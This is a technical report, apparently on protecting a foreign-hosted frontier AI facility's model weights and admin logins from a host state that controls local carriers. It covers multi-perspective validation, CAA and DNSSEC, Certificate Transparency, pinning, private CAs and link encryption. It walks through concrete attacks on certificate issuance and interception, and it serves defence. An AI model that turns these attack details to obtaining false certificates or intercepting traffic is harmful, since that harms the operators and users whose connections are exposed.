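CAs started in 2025 with a minimum of two remote perspectives. The minimum rose to three on 15 March 2026 and to four on 15 June, and will rise to five on 15 December. One perspective is allowed to fail whether the minimum is four or five, so the December change raises the number of remote perspectives an attacker must deceive from three to four.

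*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, the text of the rule, also counts two perspectives as distinct only if they are at least 500 kilometres apart. It allows unlimited attempts but forbids a CA to reuse confirmations from an earlier one, so a hijacker cannot accumulate them across attempts.

Since March 2026 the corroborating perspectives must also lie in the regions of at least two of the five internet address registries. Bonjean (2026) asked in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* whether this meant where the machines are located or where their addresses are registered. Engineers who had worked on the rule replied that it meant the machines' location, because routes vary much more with geography than with where addresses are registered. A single cloud company can therefore satisfy the rule with data centers on two continents.

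#### Two attacks on six perspectives

Suppose a CA uses six remote perspectives, so at least four must corroborate. In the first attack, the host state announces a false route for the operator's American name servers and asks for the DNS check. Because the false route is no more specific than the true one, it captures only the primary perspective and three remote ones. The other three still reach the real name servers and find no token, so the check fails. In the second attack, the state asks for the HTTP check on admin.facility.example without announcing any route, because the requests arrive at its own carriers anyway.

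| | False route from a distance | Control of the last stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Primary perspective | Deceived | Deceived |
| Remote perspectives deceived | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Failures to corroborate | 3, with 2 allowed | 0, with 2 allowed |
| Certificate | Refused | Issued |

More perspectives would not change the second result. Requests from Oregon, Frankfurt and Singapore take different routes, but they all have to enter the building through the same two carriers, so every perspective would receive the same forged file.

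MPIC also does little against a false route that is more specific than the true one, if networks everywhere accept it. Signed routing records (ROAs) are the better defence in that case.

#### Whether Let's Encrypt already did this in 2023

Let's Encrypt began validating domains from multiple network perspectives in February 2020, more than three years before the false jabber.ru certificates (*Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*). An attacker would then have to deceive its main data center and at least two of three remote perspectives (Let's Encrypt, 2020). By March 2024, the CA was testing a fourth remote perspective (lenaunderwood, 2024, *Let's Encrypt is adding two new remote perspectives for domain validation*).

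The jabber.ru attackers therefore almost certainly passed a check from several places at once, as an attacker close to the server would. No published record shows which type of check it was. But the genuine certificates were wildcards, which cover all subdomains, and the six false ones were not. The Forum's rules don't let a CA issue a wildcard certificate after an HTTP check. This is consistent with attackers who answered web requests inside the two providers' networks and had no access to the domain's DNS.

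### Tying certificates to one account

A domain's owner can publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. CAs have had to check for this record since September 2017. The record alone would not stop the host state, which can apply to whichever CA it names. For example, a record that named only Let's Encrypt would not have stopped the jabber.ru attackers, who applied to Let's Encrypt.

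A later standard, RFC 8657, adds two parameters to the record. One specifies the CA account that may request certificates, and the other lists the permitted validation methods. The state cannot use the operator's account without the account's private key. If the record allows only the DNS method, the CA will not accept a response from the gateway's address as proof of control over the domain.

These restrictions work only if the CA receives the true record. An attacker who can forge DNS answers could send the CA a record that names the attacker's account. Cimaszewski and colleagues therefore combine the parameters with DNSSEC, which lets the CA verify that the record comes from the domain's owner.

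#### The attacker in the model

Cimaszewski and colleagues assume a network attacker who can read or change any communication between clients, servers and CAs anywhere in the world. This attacker has the powers of both a carrier next to the server and a distant hijacker, so it is stronger than the attacker MPIC is meant to stop. It is also stronger than the host state, which controls only the networks in its own country.

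They exclude attackers who take over the domain's web server or DNS server, or steal the password for its DNS account. They also assume that CAs are honest and that no parent domain is compromised. These assumptions are plausible for facility.example. The assumption about parent domains fails for facility.xx, because .xx belongs to the host state.

#### The proof

The team modelled the exchange in Tamarin, a program that proves statements about every possible run of a protocol. They proved two main properties. First, a CA that validates DNSSEC and follows the owner's policy accepts requests only from the legitimate owner, unless the owner's DNSSEC key has leaked. Second, a CA that validates DNSSEC but doesn't support the policy refuses to issue a certificate if the record carries a "critical" flag.

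The second property depends on a new type of CAA record, called "security", that the team has proposed. Under the existing rules, a CA must refuse to issue a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical record type, so older CAs would have to refuse when they encounter this one. Adding parameters to the ordinary type, which names permitted CAs, wouldn't guarantee a refusal, because every CA recognises that type and may ignore parameters it doesn't understand. The proposal is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

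The Tamarin analysis also confirmed that a CA that doesn't support the new type will issue a false certificate if the critical flag is missing. The model leaves out time limits, such as how long a CA may reuse an old validation, and it cannot show that a given CA's software follows the rules.

#### Attacks on real CAs

The researchers then attacked their own domain, hosted in a data center in Silicon Valley. In one setup, a machine between the CA and the servers altered the traffic. In another, they announced more specific false routes for their own addresses. The domain had a signed CAA record that named their account.

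They tried to block the CA's lookup of the record, to forge the record with a missing or invalid signature, and to forge the answers to the HTTP and DNS checks. A CA that validated DNSSEC and supported the account parameter refused them a certificate every time, and still issued one to the legitimate account. A CA that didn't validate DNSSEC accepted a forged record and issued the false certificate.

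An attacker can pick the weakest CA, so the team also tested six large ones. Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services, Sectigo and Certainly validated DNSSEC for these records, but GoDaddy and DigiCert's GeoTrust did not. Support for the parameters was less consistent. Without breaking any rule at the time, Sectigo issued a certificate after an HTTP check even though the test domain's record allowed only the DNS method.

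Careful domain owners had left gaps too. The Tor Project, which makes privacy software, allowed Let's Encrypt to issue certificates only to the project's own account, but its DNS record also let DigiCert and GlobalSign issue them without restriction. An attacker could have applied to either company.

#### How many domains use it

Few domains are ready for this defence. Over 90 days in early 2024, 26.9 million domains in the CA's records had a CAA record and 11.7 million had DNSSEC. Cimaszewski and colleagues give these as 13.3 and 5.88 percent, which implies a total of about 200 million domains, but elsewhere they report 400.8 million. With the larger total, both percentages would be roughly halved.

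Only 689,300 domains had both, and 74,800 had a signed record that fixed the account or required a DNS method. Low adoption does not weaken the protection for a domain that uses it. The operator needs cooperation from CAs, but not from other domain owners, and it does not need changes to its customers' software. Adding both parameters seems to take a CA little work, since one large CA did it in about two weeks of an engineer's time.

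### Rules in force and rules to come

The research led fairly directly to a change in the rules. Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required CAs to validate DNSSEC for both the CAA record and the control check wherever a domain uses it. If validation fails, the CA may not treat the failure as permission to issue. Four of the CAs the team tested already did this validation, and the two large CAs that failed the test must now do it too.

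The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarified in August that the duty to validate DNSSEC applies only to the primary perspective, so remote perspectives may skip it. This weakens the protection only slightly, because an attacker who deceives every remote perspective still fails if the primary one rejects the forged record.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) will also require every CA to obey the account and method parameters from 15 March 2027. Until then, an operator can get nearly the same protection if its CAA record names only a CA that already obeys them, such as Let's Encrypt, since all other CAs must then refuse to issue a certificate.

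The maximum certificate lifetime is also falling, from 200 days now to 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). This limits how long an attacker can use a certificate obtained through one brief hijack. It does much less against a host state that can pass the CA's check again whenever a certificate is about to expire.

### What Certificate Transparency detects

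The major browsers reject a certificate from a public CA unless it comes with signed evidence that it is in the public Certificate Transparency (CT) logs. If the host state deceives an honest CA, the certificate it obtains will normally be in the logs within a day. An operator can subscribe to a monitoring service that emails it whenever a new certificate for its domain appears there.

Certificate Transparency (CT) doesn't stop the CA from issuing the certificate, and it helps only if someone monitors the logs. The first unauthorized jabber.ru certificate was in the logs for six months before anyone at the service looked, which is why ValdikSS recommends monitoring. The alert should go to staff outside the host state, at an email address that isn't under the host state's country-code domain (.xx).

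After an alert, the operator can ask the CA to revoke the certificate, and the CA must do so within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that the validation was unreliable. Revocation protects only clients that check for it. Many programs don't check, and others accept the certificate if the check gets no answer. A carrier can easily cause this by blocking the check.

Many programs that aren't browsers also ignore CT. The command-line tool curl and the standard TLS libraries of Python, Java and Go accept a certificate without proof that it was logged. Automated uploads of weights and requests from customers' programs typically use such software. If a CA issues a certificate without logging it, a browser will reject it, but these programs will accept it and the operator's monitor won't detect it.

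### Configuring the example facility's domain

The operator should first sign facility.example with DNSSEC and keep the signing key outside the host state. It can then publish two CAA records, here for an imaginary CA called ca.example:

```
facility.example. CAA 0 issue "ca.example; accounturi=[operator's account]; validationmethods=dns-01"
facility.example. CAA 0 issuewild ";"
```

The first record allows only one CA, one account and the DNS method. The second forbids wildcard certificates, which would otherwise also cover the gateway. A CA looks for a record at admin.facility.example first and checks facility.example only if it finds none, so a looser record at admin.facility.example would override the protection there.

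If the state now repeats its five-step attack, ca.example refuses because the request comes from the wrong account and the HTTP check isn't allowed. Any other honest CA refuses because the record doesn't name it. If the state forges the record, the signature check fails, and if it blocks the lookup, the CA also refuses. The state can still prevent the facility from receiving a new certificate, but it cannot get one for itself.

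#### Mistakes that reopen the attack

The DNS method puts the CA's token under a special subdomain, which some operators redirect to a cloud company that handles renewals for them. Cimaszewski and colleagues point out that the company's domain may lack DNSSEC even if the operator's domain has it, which would let an attacker forge the company's DNS answer. The operator should avoid the redirection or make sure every domain along it is signed with DNSSEC.

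The key for the CA account should stay in the United States too. The operator can run the whole renewal from the United States because the DNS method never contacts the gateway. The gateway generates its own private key and sends out only the public half, and the operator sends back the finished certificate. If the account key were in the facility, a thief who copied it might be able to obtain a certificate without access to the DNS, because a CA may reuse an earlier successful validation for up to 200 days.

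Publishing CAA records doesn't revoke existing certificates. The host state may have obtained one before then, so the operator should search the Certificate Transparency logs for every unexpired certificate for its domains and ask the issuer to revoke any it doesn't recognise. Certificates issued before March 2026 can be valid for up to 398 days, so some will remain valid into 2027.

CAs can also issue certificates for IP addresses, and the Forum's rules allow an HTTP check for these. CAA records cover only domain names, so they don't restrict such certificates. If the engineer's program connected to 203.0.113.10 and accepted a certificate for that address, the host state could obtain one no matter how well the operator had configured its domain. The program can safely use a fixed address to avoid a DNS lookup, as long as it still requires a certificate for admin.facility.example.

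### A registry or certificate authority under orders

These records cannot protect facility.xx from its own registry. Once the registry vouches for a key that the state holds, the state can sign its own CAA record and answer to the DNS check. An honest CA finds every signature valid from every perspective and issues the certificate. The operator may see the certificate in the CT logs but has no technical way to prevent the next one.

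A dishonest CA threatens both names, because the CA itself is responsible for checking the CAA record. Cimaszewski and colleagues count roughly 60 commercial CAs, and the host state may have authority over one. Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Telia Company of Sweden are carriers that also vote in the Forum as certificate issuers. Nothing suggests that either has issued false certificates for a government, but a state with such a company could obtain both the certificate and the interception with a single order.

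An intruder can also issue false certificates without the CA's consent. Intruders who breached the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011 issued more than 500, including one that attackers used for weeks against Google users in Iran. That certificate was discovered because Chrome accepted only certain keys for Google's own sites and warned a user in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust stores, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

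A CA that issues false certificates risks going out of business, as DigiNotar did, and that risk probably deters CAs more than any technical control does. Logging has since made it much harder to use a false certificate secretly against browsers. But a state might accept the loss of a minor CA to obtain a copy of a frontier model, and an unlogged certificate used only against the facility's own programs might never be discovered. The operator can prevent this attack on the programs it controls by making them accept only keys or CAs it has chosen.

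## Certificate pinning and private certificate authorities

A program with an ordinary trust store accepts a certificate for admin.facility.example from any of more than a hundred roots. With pinning, the program still checks names, dates and signatures, but it also requires a key in the certificate chain to match a short list that the operator has chosen and stored on the program's machine.

### What a pin is

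*Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) defines a pin as the hash of a public key together with the name of the hash function. It allows only SHA-256, and the hash covers both the key and the identifier of the key's algorithm.

Suppose the gateway's chain contains the server's key *k1*, an intermediate's key *k2* and a root's key *k3*, and the engineer's program stores a set of pins *P*. The program computes *H(k1)*, *H(k2)* and *H(k3)* and continues only if at least one is in *P*. Otherwise it ends the connection before sending a request or a password, and the user cannot click past the error.

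When checking pins, the program must hash only the certificates that link the server to an accepted root. Otherwise, an attacker could add a copy of the operator's real certificate, which is public, to a false chain and pass the check. Pinning a key rather than a whole certificate lets the operator renew the certificate without changing the pins, as long as it keeps the same key.

### Server, intermediate or root

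A pin on the server's own key is the strictest, because clients reject a certificate from any CA, even a genuine one, unless it contains that key. But if the operator loses the private key and has pinned nothing else, every pinned client will refuse to connect to the real gateway. Evans and colleagues therefore require a backup pin, the hash of a second key that the operator keeps offline until needed. The operator has to guard the backup key as carefully as the first, because an attacker who steals it can impersonate the gateway and pass the pin check.

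Pinning an intermediate or a root lets the operator change server keys without updating the pin, because the client accepts any certificate for the right name that the pinned CA has signed. SAP (2021) relays advice from Apple to pin CAs' keys instead of servers' for this reason. An intermediate is a narrower choice than a root, but the CA may decide to switch to a different intermediate.

That advice is reasonable for a phone app but poor for the example facility. The host state can pass a CA's check of the gateway, so it will apply to whichever CA the operator has pinned. A pin on Let's Encrypt's root, for example, would not have stopped the jabber.ru attackers. The operator can prevent this with a signed CAA record that limits issuance to its own account with the CA, but the pin then works only if the CA obeys that record.

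Sectigo's *What Is Certificate Pinning?* warns against pinning only the root for the same reason and suggests pinning several or all certificates in the chain. Under the rule that Evans and colleagues set out, one match is enough, so a program that pins both the server's key and the root's still accepts everything it would accept if it pinned the root alone. The extra pins add security only if the program requires all of them to match.

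### A private certificate authority and two-way certificates

An operator that runs both ends of a connection can do without public CAs. It generates its own root key, uses it to certify its servers, and gives its programs a trust store containing only that root. The programs then reject certificates issued under any other root, including those from Let's Encrypt or the state's own CA.

Okta (2019), which manages logins for other businesses, described creating its own root certificates instead of relying on public ones. For servers that no browser visits, CommonsWare's *Certificate Pinning and Failing Open* (2016) suggests a simpler approach, using a self-signed certificate that the app accepts directly. Android Developers' *Network security configuration* explains how an Android app can replace the platform's list of CAs with its own.

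A private CA combines the strictness of a server pin with most of the flexibility of a CA pin. If the gateway's key is lost, the operator certifies a new one and the clients accept it without any change. In return, the operator must do the work of a CA, which includes protecting the signing key, renewing certificates on time and revoking stolen ones. Private certificates are not publicly logged, so the operator also needs its own record of what it has issued. The root key should stay offline in the United States, and any signing key inside the facility should be able to certify only the facility's own names.

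Ordinary TLS authenticates only the server. In mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client, and the client signs a record of the handshake with its private key. The gateway then admits only machines the operator has certified.

This also defeats relaying. Suppose the engineer's laptop has accepted the state's machine as the gateway. The laptop signs a record of its handshake with that machine. The real gateway took part in a different handshake, with different Diffie-Hellman values, so the laptop's signature doesn't match and the gateway refuses the session. The state's machine can still show the engineer a false login page and collect what she types, so the client also has to check the server strictly.

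### Four attacks on a pinned connection

Pinning doesn't stop a false route or a false DNS answer from sending the engineer's connection to the state's machine, but the machine must then present a certificate. A copy of the gateway's real certificate would pass the chain, name and pin checks, but the machine can't sign the handshake without the gateway's private key. If the machine sends a certificate it made itself, the chain doesn't end in a root the program accepts. An ordinary TLS client would also reject the connection in both cases.

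Pinning makes a difference when the state has a certificate that the laptop would otherwise accept. If the state's root is in the laptop's system trust store, its certificate passes the chain check, and the state can sign the handshake with its own key. The program then hashes the keys in the chain, finds none of them on its list and closes the connection. If the state instead obtains a genuine certificate for admin.facility.example from a CA, the connection fails at the same step unless the operator has pinned that CA.

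| What the state has | Ordinary trust store | Public CA's key pinned | Server's key pinned | Private CA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false route or DNS answer alone | Fails at chain or handshake signature | Fails at chain or handshake signature | Fails at chain or handshake signature | Fails at chain or handshake signature |
| Its own root in the system trust store | Succeeds | Fails at pin | Fails at pin | Fails at chain |
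| A genuine certificate from another CA | Succeeds | Fails at pin | Fails at pin | Fails at chain |
| A genuine certificate from the pinned CA | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails at pin | Fails at chain |

The second row assumes that the program applies its pins even to roots someone has added to the device, which browsers don't do. The last column assumes that the program uses only the operator's own trust store, not the system's.

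### Tying the login to the session

Channel binding catches an interceptor after the client has accepted a false certificate. Both ends derive a short value from their TLS session, and the client includes it in the calculation that proves it knows the password.

An interceptor shares a different secret with each side, so the two sessions produce different binding values, *v1* on the client's side and *v2* on the server's. The client sends a code computed from its password, some random numbers and *v1*. The server repeats the computation with *v2* and gets a different code, so the login fails. The interceptor can't correct the code because it doesn't know the password.

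Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023), a response from the makers of another XMPP chat server, calls this the ultimate protection against such attacks because it works even if the attacker has a valid certificate. At jabber.ru, the first intercepted login from a program that supported it would have failed, months before the interception was discovered. The administrators would also have had a specific error to investigate, because such a mismatch has few innocent explanations on a service that handles its own encryption.

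"Ultimate" slightly overstates the protection, which holds only if the client requires channel binding. Otherwise, an interceptor can claim that the server supports only plain passwords, and a client that accepts this claim will send the password. The method also protects only the login, so the interceptor can read anything valuable the client sends beforehand.

SSH has a similar protection. A user who logs in with a key signs an identifier for that session, so an interceptor can't reuse the signature in another one. Hardware security keys for websites usually provide less protection here than people expect, because they bind a login to the website's domain name, and the state's false certificate has the right name.

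### Why browsers gave up on pinning by websites

Chrome's built-in pins for Google's sites exposed the false DigiNotar certificate. They also helped to expose a CA certificate that the Turkish company TURKTRUST issued by mistake in 2012, according to Entrust's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017). Google couldn't build pins for every website into the browser, so its engineers designed HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), which let any site send its own. On a first visit, the site sent the browser a list of the keys to expect and how long the list was valid. The browser enforced the list on later visits.

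HPKP left the first visit unprotected, and an attacker who intercepted it could send pins of their own. The real site would then fail for that visitor until the pins expired. This danger, known as hostile pinning, threatened even sites that had never used HPKP. Site owners could also lock out their visitors by mistake, and they had no quick remedy because the corrected pins had to arrive over the connection that the browser was refusing.

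Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed dropping HPKP from Chrome for these reasons, though he knew of no confirmed case of hostile pinning. An August 2016 survey of the million most popular sites had found only 375 using HPKP. Site owners also struggled to choose reliable keys, because CAs rearrange their intermediates independently and devices accept different roots. Chrome removed the feature in January 2019, and Keeler (2019), in *intent to unship*, announced that Firefox was disabling it too, as "too dangerous to use".

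Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency instead. Several people who replied to him objected that the logs detect false certificates but don't prevent them. Prevention matters more to the example facility than to most websites, because stolen model weights are hard to recover. HPKP's main fault was how it delivered pins to strangers' browsers, and an operator avoids that problem by installing pins on its own machines before the first connection.

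### The exemption for locally installed roots

Chrome and Firefox still enforce a small built-in list of pins, but both skip the check when a certificate leads back to a root that someone has added to the device. Firefox's default setting is called "Allow User MITM", according to Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Public Key Pinning*, and a stricter setting removes the exemption.

According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, Chrome exempts privately added roots from pin checks because anyone who can add a root to a computer can also change the browser. *Key pinning should clarify status of pin validation with private trust anchors*, a message to the standards group that wrote the HPKP rules, adds that such a person could turn pinning off altogether. Skipping the check for one root does less harm than that, because pins still work against public CAs.

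This argument fits the embassies in Moscow, where the attackers' program had administrator rights, but it fits Kazakhstan badly. The government there had no access to people's computers. It persuaded the owners to add the root themselves and could not have rewritten their browsers. Chrome pins Google's sites, which made up more than half of the targeted domains, but the exemption made those pins useless. Sundara Raman and colleagues therefore conclude that pinning would not have prevented the interception.

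Strict pins would have stopped the government from reading Gmail through Chrome, but they would also have locked out users who had installed the root certificate. That is a poor result for someone who needs to read email, but a server with a copy of a frontier model should lose its connection rather than have it intercepted.

The exemption can also surprise careful users. A Firefox user called dkg complained in a bug report that he had lost pinning protection on the rest of the web by installing one root for a few private sites. An operator that adds its private root to staff browsers creates the same weakness. Those browsers also still trust the public roots, so the operator doesn't get a closed trust store.

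### Advice for and against

Current guidance on pinning looks contradictory. Gamache and Wall, in *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, a guide from the software security group OWASP, argue that pinning nearly always creates more risk than reward, but OWASP's standard for mobile apps, *MASVS-NETWORK-2*, requires it for every server the developer controls. GitHub's *Android missing certificate pinning* describes an automatic code check that marks unpinned connections as bad. *Network security precautions in Android* (2026) reports that Android's documentation advises against pinning and asks developers who do it anyway to include several backup pins. In *SSL Pinning in iOS Without Bundled Certificates*, an Apple engineer answering a developer calls pinning a two-edged sword and confirms that Apple endorses no particular practice for changing keys.

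The certificate authority DigiCert warns website and app owners that pinning is error-prone and can cut them off from their users, but DigiCert's *Implement SSL certificate pinning*, written for makers of connected devices, recommends pinning.

Differences in who controls the client explain much of the disagreement over pinning. Gamache and Wall accept pinning if the same party controls both ends and can keep the pins matched to the server's keys. InfoQ (2023) reports that Google's engineers hold a similar view and still see uses for pinning in browsers, automatic updates and package managers. The weights transfer and administrator logins at the example facility easily meet Gamache and Wall's condition.

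Gamache and Wall also argue that audits, public logs, CAA records and checks from several places on the internet have made public CAs much safer. This is persuasive for most websites, but the checks from several places all reach the example facility through a host-state carrier, and many of the facility's programs ignore the logs. A cautious operator could follow their criteria and still decide to pin.

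### The example facility's connections

To transfer model weights, the operator runs the sending program in the United States and the receiving server in the facility. A private CA with mutual TLS suits this connection well. The connection then needs no public certificate, so the host state gains nothing by deceiving a public CA.

Administrator logins can have the same protection if engineers use a dedicated program or SSH. An SSH client stores a server's key and warns the user if it changes, which works as a pin as long as the operator installs the right key before the first login. Logging in through a browser is less secure because the browser will still accept a genuine certificate that the state has obtained from a public CA. Mutual TLS stops the state from relaying the session, but it doesn't stop a fake page from collecting a password.

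Hardware attestation already works partly this way, because the program that checks a chip's report accepts only the chip maker's keys. The operator can also use its private CA to issue the certificate for the server that releases decryption keys. It can run its own clock server with Network Time Security, a version of NTP that begins with a TLS connection. However, a machine whose clock is badly wrong may reject the clock server's certificate, so it needs to start with a roughly correct time.

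Pinning is harder for software suppliers' servers because the operator doesn't control them, and a pin may fail whenever a supplier changes its keys or its hosting company. It is usually better to check the supplier's signature on the software, since suppliers change their signing keys less often. The operator can also download updates in the United States, test them there and send them to the facility from its own server over a connection that its private CA protects, so that the facility never contacts the supplier.

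Now that browsers have dropped HPKP, the operator can't set pins in customers' browsers itself. It could ask browser makers to add its domain to their built-in pin lists, but those lists cover very few companies, and the exemption for added roots would still apply. The operator has more control over connections made through software it supplies. A phone app or programming library can contain pins or the operator's private root, and a large customer such as a bank might agree to mutual TLS.

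If that bank has installed the state's root and uses a program that accepts it, the carrier's machine can still receive a prompt when mutual TLS is the only protection. The machine can't pass the prompt on to the real service, so the bank gets no genuine answer and will probably notice. If the program also uses pins, the prompt never leaves the bank in a form the carrier can read.

### How pinning fails

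#### Lost and stolen keys

If the operator loses every pinned key, it has to get new pins to each client by some other route, which for the facility may mean sending a person. Google's Android developer tools warn about a milder mistake, giving an app no second pin, which can stop the app from working when the site changes its certificate. A company may also break its own pins through an unrelated policy. Gamache and Wall recall that many companies required a new key pair for every certificate, although reusing the old key was often the only way to recover from a pinning error.

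A stolen key is worse, because pinned clients keep accepting it until someone removes the pin. The operator should decide in advance how to remove pins quickly.

#### Blocked updates

Gamache and Wall recommend sending new pins as signed data. The host state can't alter a signed list of pins without breaking the signature, but a carrier can drop the list or replay an old one. Numbering the lists lets a machine reject an older version, but a machine that receives no list will continue to accept a stolen key.

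Many designs make pins expire to avoid permanent lockouts. Stark (2022), in *Changes to Chromium's public key pinning implementation*, explains that Chrome stops checking its built-in list of pins after ten weeks without an update. CommonsWare likewise advises app developers to let pins expire. This is sensible for a shopping app, but it lets a host state defeat pinning by blocking updates. The state waits for the pins to expire, or moves the machine's clock forward if it can, and then presents its genuine certificate.

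The facility's programs should refuse to connect once their pins have expired. This can cause outages, but the host state could cause one anyway by cutting the line. The main drawback is that once the line is restored, the machines still need fresh pins before they can connect. The operator can reduce this problem by setting long expiry periods and installing backup keys well ahead of time.

#### Inspection equipment

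Pinned programs stop working on a company network that inspects employees' traffic, because the inspection machine's certificates fail the pin check. The operator should exempt connections to the facility from inspection, so that staff can treat every pin failure on those connections as an alarm. If staff are told to turn off the pins or accept the warning, engineers who learn to do this at headquarters will also do it in a hotel in the host state, where the certificate may come from someone other than the company.

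The host state might also require inspection equipment at the facility's external network connection. Whatever its software settings, the operator would then have to choose openly between breaking that rule and giving up its pins.

#### An altered client

Pins are data on a computer, and anyone who controls the computer can change them. Gamache and Wall call it dangerous to expect pinning to help on a compromised machine, because that assumes an intruder skilled enough to break in would leave the pins alone. The attackers' program in the Moscow embassies could have removed any pins it found.

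The read-only, attested system image that protects the trust store on the facility's servers can also protect the pins. An engineer's laptop is harder to protect this way, since she installs programs on it and carries it through airports. The safest laptop to take to the host state is a newly prepared one that holds only credentials the operator can cancel the same day.

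## Private backbones and encrypted tunnels

Pinning stops a program from accepting the wrong machine, but carriers and public routing still determine where its packets go. An operator can take its traffic off the public internet by linking its sites with a private backbone. Carriers and cloud companies sell several quite different products as "private", a label that usually refers to who else may use the line, not to whether the carrier can read the traffic.

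### What carriers sell as private

If the operator wants a private line from the example facility to its training site in the United States, the cheapest offer will probably be a virtual circuit. The carrier labels the operator's packets and keeps their routes in a separate table, but the packets share cables and routers with other customers' packets. A leased wavelength gives the operator one colour of light on a fibre that carries many. With dark fibre, the operator rents an unused strand and attaches its own optical equipment at both ends.

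A direct connection to a cloud provider links the operator's router to the provider's, usually in a shared building where many networks meet. The provider's backbone carries the traffic from there. A satellite link goes from a dish on the roof to a satellite and down to a ground station, which may be in another country.

| Link | Equipment inside the host state | Can a false public BGP route divert it? |
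|---|---|---|
| Virtual circuit | The carrier owns everything except the operator's routers | No, but the carrier can reroute it |
| Leased wavelength | The carrier owns the fibre, the amplifiers and usually the optical equipment | No, but the carrier can reroute it |
| Dark fibre | The operator owns the equipment at its end; a carrier or utility owns the strand and often the amplifier sites | No, but the owner can tap the strand |
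| Direct cloud connection | A carrier often owns the stretch to the meeting point, and the cloud provider owns its router there | Not on the link itself |
| Satellite | The operator or satellite company owns the dish; the company or a local partner owns any ground station | Not in space, but possibly after the traffic reaches the ground |

Even an operator that uses dark fibre remains under the host state's control. The fibre has to leave the country through a border crossing or a cable landing station, and the state licenses whoever runs that facility.

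Although a false DNS answer can't reroute these lines, it can cause a program to bypass them. If the facility also has ordinary internet access and a program receives a public address for the training site, its connection may leave through the ordinary exit. Many companies also configure their networks to switch to the internet when a private line fails. The host state could then disable the line and wait for the traffic to appear on public routes. The operator should prevent sensitive traffic from switching to the internet, or encrypt the backup path as it does the main one.

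### The taps on Google's and Yahoo's lines

The best evidence that a private line is not confidential comes from documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a reprint of a Washington Post report, describes MUSCULAR, a project that the NSA ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The two agencies copied entire data flows, at undisclosed points, from the fibre that Yahoo and Google each used to connect their data centers.

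Each company had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for its exclusive use. Guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks protected the buildings at either end, and insiders thought the network between them was safe too. It wasn't, because users' connections were encrypted only as far as the point where the public internet met Google's internal network, and the data then travelled between data centers unencrypted. An NSA slide marked that point with a smiley face and a note that encryption was "added and removed here!"

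GCHQ stored the copied traffic in a buffer that held three to five days of data. NSA tools unpacked the companies' internal data formats and filtered out material of no interest, such as pages collected by Google's web crawler. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the project sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters. Some contained only the senders and times of emails, while others included text, audio or video. Yahoo's network sometimes moved a user's whole email archive from one site to another, so a tap could capture years of messages at once.

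American officials declined to confirm or deny the report. Google said it was unaware of the activity, and its chief legal officer later condemned the interception of data from "our private fiber networks", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). The documents don't show whether any carrier helped. A host state with its own carriers could order them to copy the optical signal or the packets at their equipment, so it would not need a secret tap.

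Google had announced a month before the report that it was racing to encrypt these links. Yahoo had announced no such plan.

Some organisations still send internal traffic over satellite links without encryption. For *Don't Look Up* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues pointed a consumer satellite dish at 39 geostationary satellites from one site in California and recorded traffic from 411 transponders, the relays that a satellite's customers rent. Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. The team picked up phone calls and text messages on their way to remote mobile masts, a retailer's inventory records and traffic from cash machines. Most of the common satellite terminals could encrypt, but their owners had not switched it on. The team concludes that many organisations treat a satellite as just another internal link. They put the cost of an interception station at about 600 dollars,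 so hobbyists as well as states could intercept this traffic.

### Encrypting the link

MACsec is a standard for encrypting Ethernet frames, the units in which data crosses a single network link. According to IEEE's *802.1AE*, the devices on a link first authenticate one another, then one of them acts as the key server and distributes the short-term keys that protect the frames. The receiver can detect frames that are forged, altered or unreadable. The keys stay in the network equipment at the two ends of the link, and this equipment can encrypt at close to the full speed of the line.

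MACsec protects one hop at a time. Seaman, the standard's editor, explains in *MACsec hops* that a hop can cross several of a carrier's switches. The switches only need each frame's source and destination hardware addresses, which MACsec leaves readable, as Nokia notes. If the operator owns the equipment at both ends of the hop, the carrier can forward the frames but can't decrypt them.

The protection fails if the other end of the hop belongs to the carrier. The carrier's router then holds a key, decrypts each frame and encrypts it again for the next hop, and anyone who controls the router can read every frame while it is decrypted. Seaman quotes the standard's warning that MACsec cannot protect against attacks that the trusted devices make possible. An operator who buys an "encrypted line" from a host-state carrier therefore needs to ask who holds the keys at each end.

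### Encrypting the whole path

IPsec works on internet packets rather than Ethernet frames, so it can protect traffic across any number of networks. Suppose the operator puts one IPsec gateway at the training site and another inside the facility:

1. The gateways exchange Diffie-Hellman values, and each proves its identity with a certificate or a secret that both already hold.
2. When the Californian engineer sends a packet to a machine in the facility, the American gateway encrypts the entire packet, including its addresses. It adds a code that reveals any alteration and a new header with only the two gateways' addresses.
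3. The carriers forward the packet using the new header.
4. The facility's gateway checks the code, decrypts the packet and delivers it.

WireGuard, a newer program, does the same job with fewer options. Each gateway has a key pair and a list of its peers' public keys, and it ignores packets from anyone else. WireGuard uses these lists instead of certificate authorities, which amounts to pinning keys for an entire network.

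IPsec can be as strict, but only with the right settings. If the gateways accept any certificate from a public authority, the host state can try to obtain one as it would for a website, so the operator should use its private CA or list the exact keys the gateways may accept. A shared secret must be long and random, because an impostor who starts a handshake may be able to collect enough data to test guesses offline. The operator also has to get the first key or secret into the facility safely, preferably without sending it over a host-state carrier.

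The gateways need particular care because a flaw or stolen key in one of them exposes everything behind it. This is why the draft SL5 standard requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

#### What the carrier still sees

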